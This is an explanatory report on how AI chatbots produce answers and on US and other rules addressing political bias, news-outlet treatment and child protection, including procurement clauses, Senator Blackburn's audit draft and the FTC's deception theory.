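# Rules on political bias, equal treatment of news outlets and child protection in AI chatbots

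## How chatbots produce answers and what the three kinds of rule ask of them

A chatbot is a product that answers people in conversation using a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to predict text from large amounts of it and uses those predictions to write. ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic, are two of the best known. People ask chatbots about elections, the news, their health and their homework, and governments in several countries have proposed or adopted rules on the answers. Some rules require companies to keep political bias out of the answers, some concern the news outlets that a chatbot draws on, and others require different treatment for children. All of them apply to text that no person wrote and that may change when someone asks the same question again.

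### From training text to answer

When a voter asks a chatbot "Which party's tax plan is better?", the answer comes from an LLM that the company has already trained. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in a huge collection of text, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its next prediction. What the model can write about taxes therefore depends on what people have written about them, how often, and in which language.

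That collection can already favour one political side. In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the text behind three openly documented models and used other LLMs to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the general training text was labelled left- or right-leaning, but it contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. They then put 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites to the models, thousands of times each in varied wording. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in their training text at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation over eight issues cannot prove that the documents caused the stances, and the models are small by current standards.

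The training text includes articles from news outlets. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English, and it links the gap to state control of the media. The training text also contains a lot of material that was not written for children. A model that has learned only to predict this text will continue a question about crash diets in the same way for a thirteen-year-old as for a doctor.

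The company then shapes how the model answers, using examples, ratings and written principles. In this stage, called post-training, a model that could only predict text learns to decline a request, or to set out both tax plans where it might have picked one. Anthropic has trained Claude on descriptions of character traits, one of which includes the line "my role is to inform, not to guide personal development". OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the document as the company's account of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives the company's aim on politics as a chatbot that is "objective by default, with the user in control".

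Post-training can also introduce bias. The people who rate answers have political views, and Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that raters' bias can pass into the model, often unintentionally. Bladon and Bent (2026) go further in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* and trace one kind of bias to post-training. They compared seven small models before and after post-training by describing a clash between two countries and asking which had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed almost no preference between China and its opponents. Afterwards, it favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, the shift was in the direction one would expect from the maker's home region, although a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

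The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about where bias starts, but both may be right. Ceron and colleagues studied domestic policy, while Bladon and Bent studied rivalry between countries. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a model may have leanings before post-training that their forced-choice test doesn't reveal. The post-training data that Ceron and colleagues could inspect was more lopsided than the general text, with 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. A rule that covered only one stage would probably miss bias at the other. The same applies to child safety. If the post-training examples leave out a certain kind of harmful question, the model may answer it.

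When the voter presses enter, the company places a system prompt before the question, a set of standing instructions that Fortune (2025) describes as "always-on". Anthropic publishes much of its own. In the version dated 9 November 2026, published in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic instructs Claude to treat every party with the same willingness, effort and tone. If the voter wants a description of the tax plans, Claude is to describe them without including critics or supporters. If the voter wants a judgment, Claude is to give the arguments that real critics or supporters make, then the strongest ones on the other side, without giving its own verdict on what is contested. Anthropic also instructs Claude to keep the conversation suitable for young people if it suspects that the user is a minor, and otherwise to assume a capable adult, so a child who writes like an adult gets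 the same answer as an adult.

Many chatbots then use retrieval, which means fetching web pages or articles while answering so that the model can use and cite them. Claude Opus 5 has no reliable knowledge of anything after May 2026, so it can get information about a tax plan from that autumn's campaign only from a search or from the user. The search service ranks the pages, some publishers block the company's software, and the model picks from what is left. If the top results are three articles from newspapers that oppose one of the plans, the answer may repeat their figures and their choice of what to mention, even if the model was even-handed before the search. Retrieval can also give a child diet advice written for adults. Outsiders see little of the instructions that govern this step. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce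 song lyrics* that when he asked Claude about its instructions, it described further blocks of instructions on web search, citations and memory that Anthropic does not publish. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Willison also got Claude to explain in detail a feature that the published text no longer mentioned.

Last, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and it does so partly by lot. It gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula that *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out:

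P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over all candidate tokens, and T, the temperature, sets how much chance affects the choice. Suppose that after the words "The better plan is" only two continuations were possible, Party A's with a score of 2 and Party B's with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software would pick Party A's 73% of the time and Party B's 27%. At 0.5, it would pick Party A's 88% of the time, and close to zero, every time. A mild preference in the scores can thus look like indecision at one setting and firm support at another. Even rare unsafe replies are a concern when children ask questions, because a reply with a probability of one in ten thousand will still reach someone if enough children ask.

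### Why the same question gets different answers

Chance alone produces a lot of variation in wording. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeats of identical prompts to GPT-4o mini, a small older OpenAI model, produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs even at temperature zero. At 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. Outputs vary at zero because companies process many users' requests in batches, on different chips, and the scores shift slightly depending on which other requests are in the batch. Testers cannot always turn the randomness down. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. In the same paper, three runs of one software task gave somewhat different outputs but a success rate near 96% each time, so new wording need not mean a new position.

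Fisher and colleagues observe that a model could be neutral on average and still biased in a particular answer. For example, a chatbot might endorse Party A's tax plan in 2% of conversations, Party B's in another 2%, and neither in the rest. If a million voters each had one conversation with it, the chatbot would be balanced on average, but 40,000 of them would have received an endorsement. This would break a rule against bias that applies to each answer, but not one that applies only to the average. A single screenshot isn't enough to show that a chatbot complies with either kind of rule.

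Answers also depend on the user. Asking in another language can be enough to change them, as the Chinese results show. In Bladon and Bent's test, the French model Mistral favoured France only when they wrote in French, although it often did not choose between the options as required, so its figures are less reliable than the others. Memory can also change an answer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a passage to its Model Spec in October 2026 on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. Someone who has spent weeks asking about childcare costs may well get a tax answer that starts with child benefits.

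Companies also change their chatbots over time. In its July 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic asked for fairness on contested topics in general terms. On 30 October it added the passage on parties and candidates. On 9 November it added another on voting, which tells Claude to organise the choices around what the user cares about and lets it name a candidate who fits, but never a party. A voter who asked Claude for help on 1 November and again on 10 November was therefore using a chatbot with the same name but different rules.

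Models from the same company also differ. The instructions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, contain the general rules but nothing on parties. That model's knowledge runs to the end of June, a month later than Opus 5's. Users do not always know which model is answering, because Anthropic passes questions meant for Fable to Opus 5 on some sensitive topics, such as cybersecurity. This happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Anyone who tests Claude through its API, the interface other software uses to send it questions, is testing a different setup, because the company's changes to the system prompt do not apply there, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. An auditor who wants to know what ordinary users see has to record the model, date, language, account and means of access.

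### Three meanings of political neutrality

People who want a politically neutral chatbot may want it to refuse to take sides, to treat each side equally, or to follow the evidence even when it favours one side. A single answer can satisfy all three aims on many questions, but on the tax question they require different answers.

Suppose both parties promise their plan will not add to the national debt. Every independent estimate supports Party A's promise and shows a large shortfall in Party B's plan. A chatbot that refuses to take sides describes the plans without saying which is better, or declines to answer. One that gives equal treatment writes as much about each plan, in the same tone and with comparable objections, so that swapping the party names would not change the shape of the answer. If it spends a paragraph on the shortfall in Party B's plan, it must spend another on problems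 with Party A's. A chatbot that follows the evidence reports that Party A's promise holds up and Party B's does not. Supporters of Party B will see that this answer criticises only their side, and a test that counts criticisms would score it as one-sided.

There is a serious case for each approach. Refusing to take sides keeps a private company from steering a very large number of votes, and a refusal is hard to mistake for an endorsement. But it leaves the voter without help, and Fisher and colleagues argue that silence can favour whoever is already stronger. Even an evasive answer can seem to take a side. A chatbot that is asked what share of a budget should go to schools, and replies with the current share, may seem to approve of it. Equal treatment respects the fact that reasonable citizens disagree, and outsiders can check it without first deciding who is right. Its known weakness is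 false balance, where a weak claim gains credibility from being presented beside a strong one. Following the evidence helps a voter who wants to know whether the figures add up. Critics reply that the same company or government whose bias people feared would decide which questions the evidence has settled. Evidence also cannot settle questions of values, such as whether lower taxes matter more than better services.

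In its November instructions, Anthropic tries to satisfy all three. The instructions tell Claude to treat the parties alike, to let its answers differ only where the facts differ, and to state settled facts plainly without taking a side on the rest. This is a sensible compromise, but people can still dispute which facts are settled. A harder standard would require answers to leave both parties equally well off. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls thought political institutions could not be neutral in their effects. A chatbot company could hardly promise such neutrality either, because an accurate account of the two parties' tax plans may win votes for one of them.

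### Outlets, children and the legal routes

Rules on news outlets call for even treatment of sources, meaning that a chatbot should not favour or exclude publishers without a good reason when it selects, cites or displays their work. People disagree about what counts as even, since equal access to the search, equal standards of quality and equal numbers of citations would produce different lists of sources. For the tax question, the choice of standard could determine whether the voter reads about the hole in Party B's plan in a newspaper that supports Party B or in one that opposes it.

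Child-protection rules require a chatbot to treat users under a certain age, often 18, differently from older users, whereas Anthropic tells Claude to treat all users the same way on voting questions, whatever their party or personal characteristics. With younger users, the chatbot may have to withhold sexual content, respond with more care to talk of self-harm, or avoid posing as a romantic partner. The company therefore needs some form of age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, from identity documents to estimates based on behaviour. Mistakes can leave children unprotected or give adults the version of the product meant for children.

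Governments have four main legal ways to pursue these goals. They can set conditions on what their own agencies buy, as President Trump did in a July 2025 order on "unbiased" and "truth-seeking" models. The order applies only to agencies, but according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*, it will probably affect products for everyone because training separate versions is expensive. Consumer-protection law lets an authority act against a company that misleads people about its product, for example by advertising a slanted chatbot as neutral or a risky one as safe for teenagers. A legislature can also pass a law that sets a duty for chatbots and penalties for violating it. Election law governs what voters may hear about parties and candidates, and can extend to a chatbot that recommends one.

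## The US federal buying rule on unbiased AI and Senator Blackburn's plan for yearly audits

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. ("Woke" is a mostly hostile word for progressive views on race, sex and identity.) The order covers the LLMs that federal agencies buy. It left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. The office's director, Russell Vought, supplied them on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo's stated aim is reliable outputs free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas".

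The case for such a rule holds whichever way chatbots lean politically. An official who uses an LLM to summarise public comments on a tax proposal, or to draft letters to people claiming benefits, may pass on the model's slant, and the people affected cannot choose to deal with a different government. Buyers also routinely specify what they want from products. But it is hard to write a specification for neutrality that a vendor can meet and an agency can check.

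### What the two principles require

Trump's order sets two requirements, called the Unbiased AI Principles. Under the truth-seeking requirement, an LLM "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must also prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

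The ideological neutrality principle requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their responses to suit an ideological dogma. The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into what the model writes, except where the user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible" to the user.

The part of the exception about prompts is easy to apply. If a Treasury official asks for the best case for Party A's tax plan and the model gives a partisan answer, the developer has not broken the rule, because the official asked for it. Without this exception, officials could not use the model to prepare for hostile questions at a hearing.

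"Readily accessible" is looser, and Vought does not define it. It seems to let a developer build in a contested judgment as long as users can easily find out about it, for instance from a published system prompt. Anthropic's published instructions on how Claude should treat parties and candidates would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a document on a company's website is enough if the official never opens it and the answer on the screen looks neutral.

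The order does settle one dispute about what neutrality means, because it favours following the evidence over giving each party the same number of criticisms. Suppose again that every independent estimate shows a shortfall in Party B's tax plan. Truth-seeking requires the model to report the shortfall, and ideological neutrality does not forbid it, since reporting an estimate is hardly manipulating a response. Critics can object that the officials who judge whether an answer about climate or vaccines is truthful work for a president with views on both. Supporters can reply that private companies, which voters cannot remove, make those judgments now.

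### What vendors must hand over

Since the date of the memo, agencies have had to put terms on both principles into every new solicitation or order for an LLM. Where practicable, they should also add these terms to existing contracts before using an option to extend them. By 11 March 2026, agencies also had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to national security systems too. Before using a model under a free open-source licence, agencies need only look into whether it fits the principles.

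Every vendor must supply a minimum set of documents:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and benchmark scores
- guides for users
- a channel for complaints about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

None of these has to include a test for political bias, so a vendor could provide them all and the agency might still not know whether the model treats the two parties alike.

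Agencies may ask vendors for more information, and Vought suggests they may need to for chatbots that serve the public. They can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. His example is the paired-prompt test, in which the tester makes the same request from two opposing political sides and compares the answers. An agency could see, for example, whether the model writes as good a speech for Party B's tax plan as for Party A's.

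Agencies may also ask about changes that a developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include European and US state laws. Many supporters of the order suspect that such laws introduce slant. In the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Mike Davis of the conservative Article III Project attacks "coercive 'algorithmic discrimination' mandates that force false outputs".

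An agency could use the optional documents to find a system prompt that tells the model to treat one party leniently, or to learn that a vendor had never run a political test or had tested only a few topics. But the vendor would have chosen the test prompts and graded the answers. Agencies often buy through resellers, and Vought concedes that what a reseller can supply depends on how far the developer cooperates. The agency also needs the instructions that apply to its own installation, since Anthropic's published system prompt does not cover software that reaches Claude through the API.

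### What "intentionally encode" covers

Unless the exception applied, a developer would clearly break the rule by instructing its model to play down one party's scandals, telling the people who rate answers to mark down conservative ones, or choosing training articles in order to bias the model.

Much of the slant that researchers have measured may be unintentional. The leftward balance that Ceron and colleagues found in training text can arise without anyone choosing documents for their politics, and raters can pass on their views without meaning to. A model slanted for these reasons could fail a test of its answers even if its developer complied with the ban on intentional encoding.

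A developer might also measure a slant and release the model anyway. Knowing about a slant is different from intending it, but the law sometimes treats the two alike. In US tort law, for example, a person who is substantially certain that a result will follow from their act generally counts as intending it. Vought does not say whether knowledge is enough here.

Developers also make deliberate choices that they do not regard as political. A company may train its model to avoid demeaning descriptions of transgender people and consider this ordinary courtesy or safety, while a critic may see it as a judgment on a contested question. The company encoded the choice on purpose, so the dispute is about whether it is "ideological", another word that Vought leaves undefined.

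The broader sentence about "neutral, nonpartisan tools" does not mention intent, although its word "manipulate" suggests a purpose. An agency could try to rely on that sentence to avoid the problem of intent. This reading has some support elsewhere in the memo, where staff are told to report outputs, since staff who read a slanted answer cannot see what anyone intended.

Limiting the rule to intentional bias makes sense because no developer can promise that a model will never give a slanted answer, and without the limit an agency might be able to cancel a contract over answers that nobody planned. But a slanted answer affects readers in the same way whatever the developer intended, and intent is hard to prove from a model card.

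The remedies narrow the gap somewhat. Vought tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, meaning important enough that a breach can justify ending the contract. Termination is reserved for vendors that refuse to correct a problem an agency has identified. If an agency sends a vendor fifty slanted answers from its model and the vendor changes nothing, the vendor can no longer claim it was unaware of them, although the agency still has to show that the answers broke the rule. The memo does not require agencies to publish complaints or their outcomes, so a dispute could begin and end without outsiders knowing about it.

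### The Energy Department's clause

Agencies write their own contract terms, and some have gone further than the order. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a full clause for them to insert in contracts. The clause applies where AI is a predominant part of the purchase. It makes a large exception for management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the national laboratories, because the department has not yet worked out how to apply the policy to research.

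The clause forbids an AI system to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, whether or not the bias is intentional. Only a further ban, on putting partisan framing into answers to general questions, requires intent. A contractor whose model picked up a political bias from its training text could therefore comply with the order's ban on intentional encoding and still break its contract with the department.

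The clause's exception is also narrower than the order's. It allows a one-sided answer when the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, but it omits the order's allowance for judgments that users can readily find out about. As a result, a contractor that publishes its entire system prompt could still be in breach.

The accuracy requirement is weaker than the neutrality requirement. On accuracy, the contractor promises reasonably designed processes, such as curated sources and suitable benchmarks. On neutrality, it must "ensure" that default answers do not promote or disadvantage any party or viewpoint. Read literally, this conflicts with an accurate answer to the tax question, because reporting the hole in Party B's plan disadvantages Party B. The department would presumably not punish a contractor for a true answer, but a cautious contractor still has a reason to make its chatbot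 avoid the subject, which would leave the official who asked without an answer.

Suppose the department buys a chatbot to answer the public's questions about energy. A tester asks it 100 times for the case for more drilling on federal land and 100 times for the case for less. In 70 of the 100 pairs, the answer for less drilling is longer and has fewer caveats. The department can send the contractor a written notice of non-compliance, and the contractor must then propose and carry out a fix within a set period at its own cost. If the contractor fails to do so, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, switch off particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or seek to terminate the contract.

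It is unclear whether 70 out of 100 is enough, because the clause sets no threshold for "material instances of systematic bias", though that wording sensibly rules out action over a single odd answer. The contractor must check its system against "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which makes it hard to tell who writes the questions. A contractor that writes its own can avoid the ones its model handles badly.

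Other terms require the contractor to re-verify compliance at least once a year unless the department sets a different schedule. The contractor must also give advance written notice of material changes reasonably likely to affect neutrality, including changes to training data or moderation settings. At the government's request, it must describe the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. These terms give the department a chance to learn that the chatbot has changed since the last test. They also apply to every subcontractor, but a small reseller may have little power to make a large developer accept them.

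### How the government-wide clause lost its neutrality rule

Many other agencies buy through contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA), so its wording could matter more than any single department's. GSA wrote several versions in 2026. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), followed the order closely but named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its only example of an ideological dogma. It also dropped the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can see. Under a strict reading, a contractor could not have designed a model to write a partisan speech on request.

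| Version | Rule on slant | When the government may suspend use | Cost of removing the model after termination for cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | No intentional encoding of partisan or ideological judgments | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap |
| June draft | No intentional introducing or embedding of such judgments | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Contractor pays up to a percentage still to be filled in, after written notice and a failure to fix the problem |
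| Final clause | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity | At any time | Contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

The June draft described intent in the most detail. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the draft listed ways a contractor might embed a judgment, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), retrieval sources and system prompts. A firm could therefore break the rule without having built the model. For example, an integrator would have risked breaking it by deliberately connecting a neutral model to a library of reports from one party's think tanks. But the draft kept the word "intentionally", so it still did not cover unintended slant.

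Both drafts also barred models from refusing a request because of the contractor's discretionary policies. Some companies try to stay neutral by having the chatbot decline to choose between parties. If a chatbot declined when an official asked which tax plan was better, the contractor might have broken the ban on refusals while trying to obey the clause's neutrality requirement.

Another disputed term let the government test models with its own benchmarks and keep them secret. Secrecy stops vendors from training their models to pass, but a vendor accused of bias may be unable to check whether the test was fair. This is a serious drawback when experts disagree about what a fair test looks like. The June draft partly addressed this by requiring the government to disclose its basis for terminating a contract.

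Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had major objections to the June draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA published its final text at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the term had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The remaining language is close to the truth-seeking principle, softened to "reasonable efforts". Some who had commented on the drafts welcomed the final text, as the headline of Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) conveys, but they still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

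The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause explicitly covers chatbots when the government is buying the LLM and runs government data through it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

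Will reports that GSA's clause still lets the government run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and gives the contractor seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias. The word "unsolicited" in effect restores the allowance for answers that the user asked for. Contractors may be worse off in one respect, because the government can now suspend a model at any time while the clause defines neutrality in less detail.

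The budget office's memo remains in force, and GSA cannot repeal it. Agencies must still include contract terms on both principles, so those that buy through GSA will probably need to add wording on neutrality themselves. Each department could then define political bias differently.

### Blackburn's yearly audits

All of these rules apply only when the government is the customer, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed a duty that would apply whoever the customer is. She released her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as a discussion draft for comment on 18 March 2026. She had been working on it with the White House, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026).

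Section 801 would require every provider of a "high-risk" AI system to have an independent third party audit it once a year for "any viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation". *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026) gives Blackburn's reason as a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures", but includes no test results to support this.

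The better argument for the audits is that they would give auditors access that outside researchers usually lack. Companies now grade their own political tests, while outside researchers mostly see only the models' answers. Ceron and colleagues could compare training text with a model's stances only because they chose models whose makers had documented the data openly. Section 801 would require the provider to give the auditor all relevant information and access to all relevant systems, and would forbid it to misrepresent any relevant fact. An auditor with those powers could read the instructions given to raters and might find out whether a slant was deliberate, which an agency cannot learn from a model card.

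The America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank aligned with Trump, favours even more openness. It wants companies to publish the subjective judgments built into their models. It also wants models to be evaluated for both "woke ideology" and Chinese Communist Party propaganda, and the results to be published.

**Which systems count.** A system is high-risk if its "deployment context" creates a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security. The plan's examples are education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, would decide which systems qualify. Software that ranks job applicants very likely would. If it marked down applicants who had volunteered for a political campaign, it would clearly be discriminating based on political affiliation.

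It is less clear whether the audit requirement covers general chatbots. The definition depends on where a system is deployed, and a general chatbot has no single setting, although one could argue that ChatGPT qualifies because pupils and job-seekers use it every day. Blackburn also defines "artificial intelligence chatbot" at the start of the bill and uses the term to impose a duty of care on developers, but does not use it in the audit section. A court might infer from this that she did not mean the audits to cover all chatbots. Unless the FTC decided otherwise, a school's tutoring program could be audited while a chatbot that voters ask about tax plans was not.

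Before the March text appeared, the National Law Review objected that the bill gave little guidance on which systems were high-risk and would impose a substantial compliance burden of its own. The March definition helps a little, but it still leaves the decision to the FTC. The agency could adapt the list as products change, but there is a risk that commissioners appointed by a president would decide which companies face a political audit.

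Section 801 of the draft gives no one the job of writing an audit method or approving auditors, though the FTC would write a curriculum for yearly ethics training. The audit must offer a "reasonable level of assurance", which in accounting means high but not absolute confidence. Accountants can give that assurance because they check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but political neutrality has no equivalent rules. On the tax question, an auditor who counted criticisms of each party would report discrimination against Party B, while one who checked the criticisms against independent estimates would find none.

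The draft does not define "viewpoint discrimination" either. In constitutional law, the term means a government favouring or penalising speech because of the opinion it expresses, so it would have to be adapted to apply to a private company's product. It might cover a chatbot that will write an essay in favour of abortion but not one against it, or a chatbot that writes both but makes one more persuasive. Since the provider would have to arrange the audit, it could look for an auditor whose definition suits it.

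Under Section 801, the provider would have to send the FTC a report on the audit's results within 180 days of finishing the audit. The FTC could penalise a company that skipped the audit, hid information or failed to report. The section does not require anyone to publish the report. Nor does it make slant itself a violation or require the provider to correct it, so a company that fully reported a large slant on time would have met its obligations. The report might still create problems for the company outside Section 801. For example, the FTC could use the findings in a deception case if the company had advertised its chatbot as neutral.

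Yearly audits also fit badly with products that change every few weeks. An auditor who finished in September 2026 would have missed the instructions on parties and voting that Anthropic gave Claude that autumn, and the FTC might not have received the report until the following March.

### The buying rule and the rest of Blackburn's draft

Blackburn would also write the federal buying rule into law, so it would outlast the budget office's memo. Section 1601 would let agencies buy only LLMs developed in accordance with unbiased AI principles. It lists "ideological neutrality" and "nonpartisanship" separately from the absence of intentionally coded judgments, which suggests that avoiding intentional bias would not be enough. But vendors could show that they meet the neutrality requirements by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A vendor with an openly slanted model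 might therefore still qualify, whereas the Energy Department's clause would exclude it.

The bill's firmest penalty applies where the government is the buyer. If an agency ended a contract because the vendor had not complied and had not fixed the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor would pay the cost of removing the model.

Section 1601, like GSA's March draft, gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its only example of a dogma. Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* presents the bias provisions as a response to "a recurring grievance" on the right. A supporter can correctly answer that an example is not a limit and that the rule would equally forbid a model that promoted a right-wing dogma, but the choice of example may still influence what vendors test first. The Constitution also limits the conditions the government may attach to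 contracts.

The draft covers child protection more fully than political bias, with more specific duties. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn describes safeguards for users under 17 on online platforms. It also describes separate requirements for chatbots and companion services, taken from a bill called the GUARD Act. The duty of care for chatbot developers protects users of all ages, and state attorneys general could enforce it alongside the FTC, whereas section 801 mentions only the FTC.

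There is much less about news outlets. The closest provision would let owners of journalistic content attach information about its origin and would forbid others from removing it. This might help a newspaper show that a chatbot had used its work, but it would not require the chatbot to treat that newspaper and its rivals equally.

### Competing federal plans and where they stand

The White House published its own legislative framework in March 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as "light-touch". The framework recommends no new federal regulator and relies on existing agencies and industry-led standards. The firm calls Blackburn's draft more prescriptive, citing the annual audits for political bias as one example. However, the CHRO Association's *Congress DOL Move Forward on White House AI Plan*, written for heads of human resources, says the bill would put nearly all of the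 framework into law. Both descriptions can be right if Blackburn adopted the White House's aims and added requirements of her own.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its opening title covers the governance of frontier models, the most capable ones, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. That title defines terms such as "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization". Both his draft and Blackburn's include outside checking, but his places it in a title about catastrophic risk, while Blackburn's auditors would look for political discrimination.

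The bill text that Blackburn released in March still had blanks for its number and committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. Before the midterm elections, the CHRO Association predicted that bills to carry out the White House framework would have almost no chance if Democrats won either chamber. Democrats won both, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). The news outlet Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) argues that strong AI legislation of some kind has become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. Child protection seems the most likely part of Blackburn's draft to survive, since the Kids Online Safety Act, which she included in it, already had support from both parties. A Democratic majority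 will be harder to persuade to support an audit that she presents as protection for conservatives.

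## Consumer-protection law against slanted answers: the FTC statement and Missouri's letters

The federal buying rules bind only companies that sell to the government, and Blackburn's audits would need an act of Congress. Consumer-protection law already applies to anyone who offers a chatbot to the US public. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general used it to demand documents from four companies over a ranking of presidents. A year later the FTC made the consumer-protection argument much more fully in a proposed policy statement. Both had trouble getting from a slanted answer to deception, which depends on what the company promised and what it did to the model.

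### How the FTC gets from slant to deception

The FTC was acting on Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 to promote one national AI policy in place of differing state laws. In section 7, he told the FTC's chairman to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models and when it overrides state laws that require changes to the models' "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) released its draft on 1 July after a 2-0 vote. Chairman Andrew Ferguson invited comments until the end of the month on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

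Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The draft applies this test to AI in four steps.

The FTC begins by arguing that AI companies have promised the public that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources. It quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", OpenAI's statement that it is working to make AI "more useful and reliable", and the description of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as "truth-seeking". The promise isn't explicit in any of these statements. The FTC infers it from the marketing as a whole and from the idea that companies sell these systems as tools for solving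 people's problems.

People now consult chatbots about health, money and relationships, and the FTC thinks they reasonably assume that the system is pursuing their aims and not someone else's. It concedes that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this. It also exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the Constitution does not protect.

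The third step is an undisclosed objective that defeats the expectation. In the FTC's main example, a company trains its model to put right "historical injustices" that it sees in the facts. Other examples are employees' political agendas and a wish, under public pressure, to avoid inflammatory answers. The theory does not cover hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of technical limits. The last step is to conclude that a company that steers its answers towards such an objective without telling users is probably deceiving them, whatever its motive.

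Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as impartial but secretly tells its raters to mark down any answer that praises Party B's tax plan. Under the FTC's argument, the company deceives a voter who asks which plan is better, even if every sentence of the answer is true. If the same slant came from training text that nobody had chosen for its politics, there would be no hidden objective and probably no deception. The draft therefore probably doesn't cover unintended slant, much like the federal buying rule, which bans only "intentionally" encoding judgments. The FTC must show that the company steered the model, but the company's reason for doing so doesn't matter.

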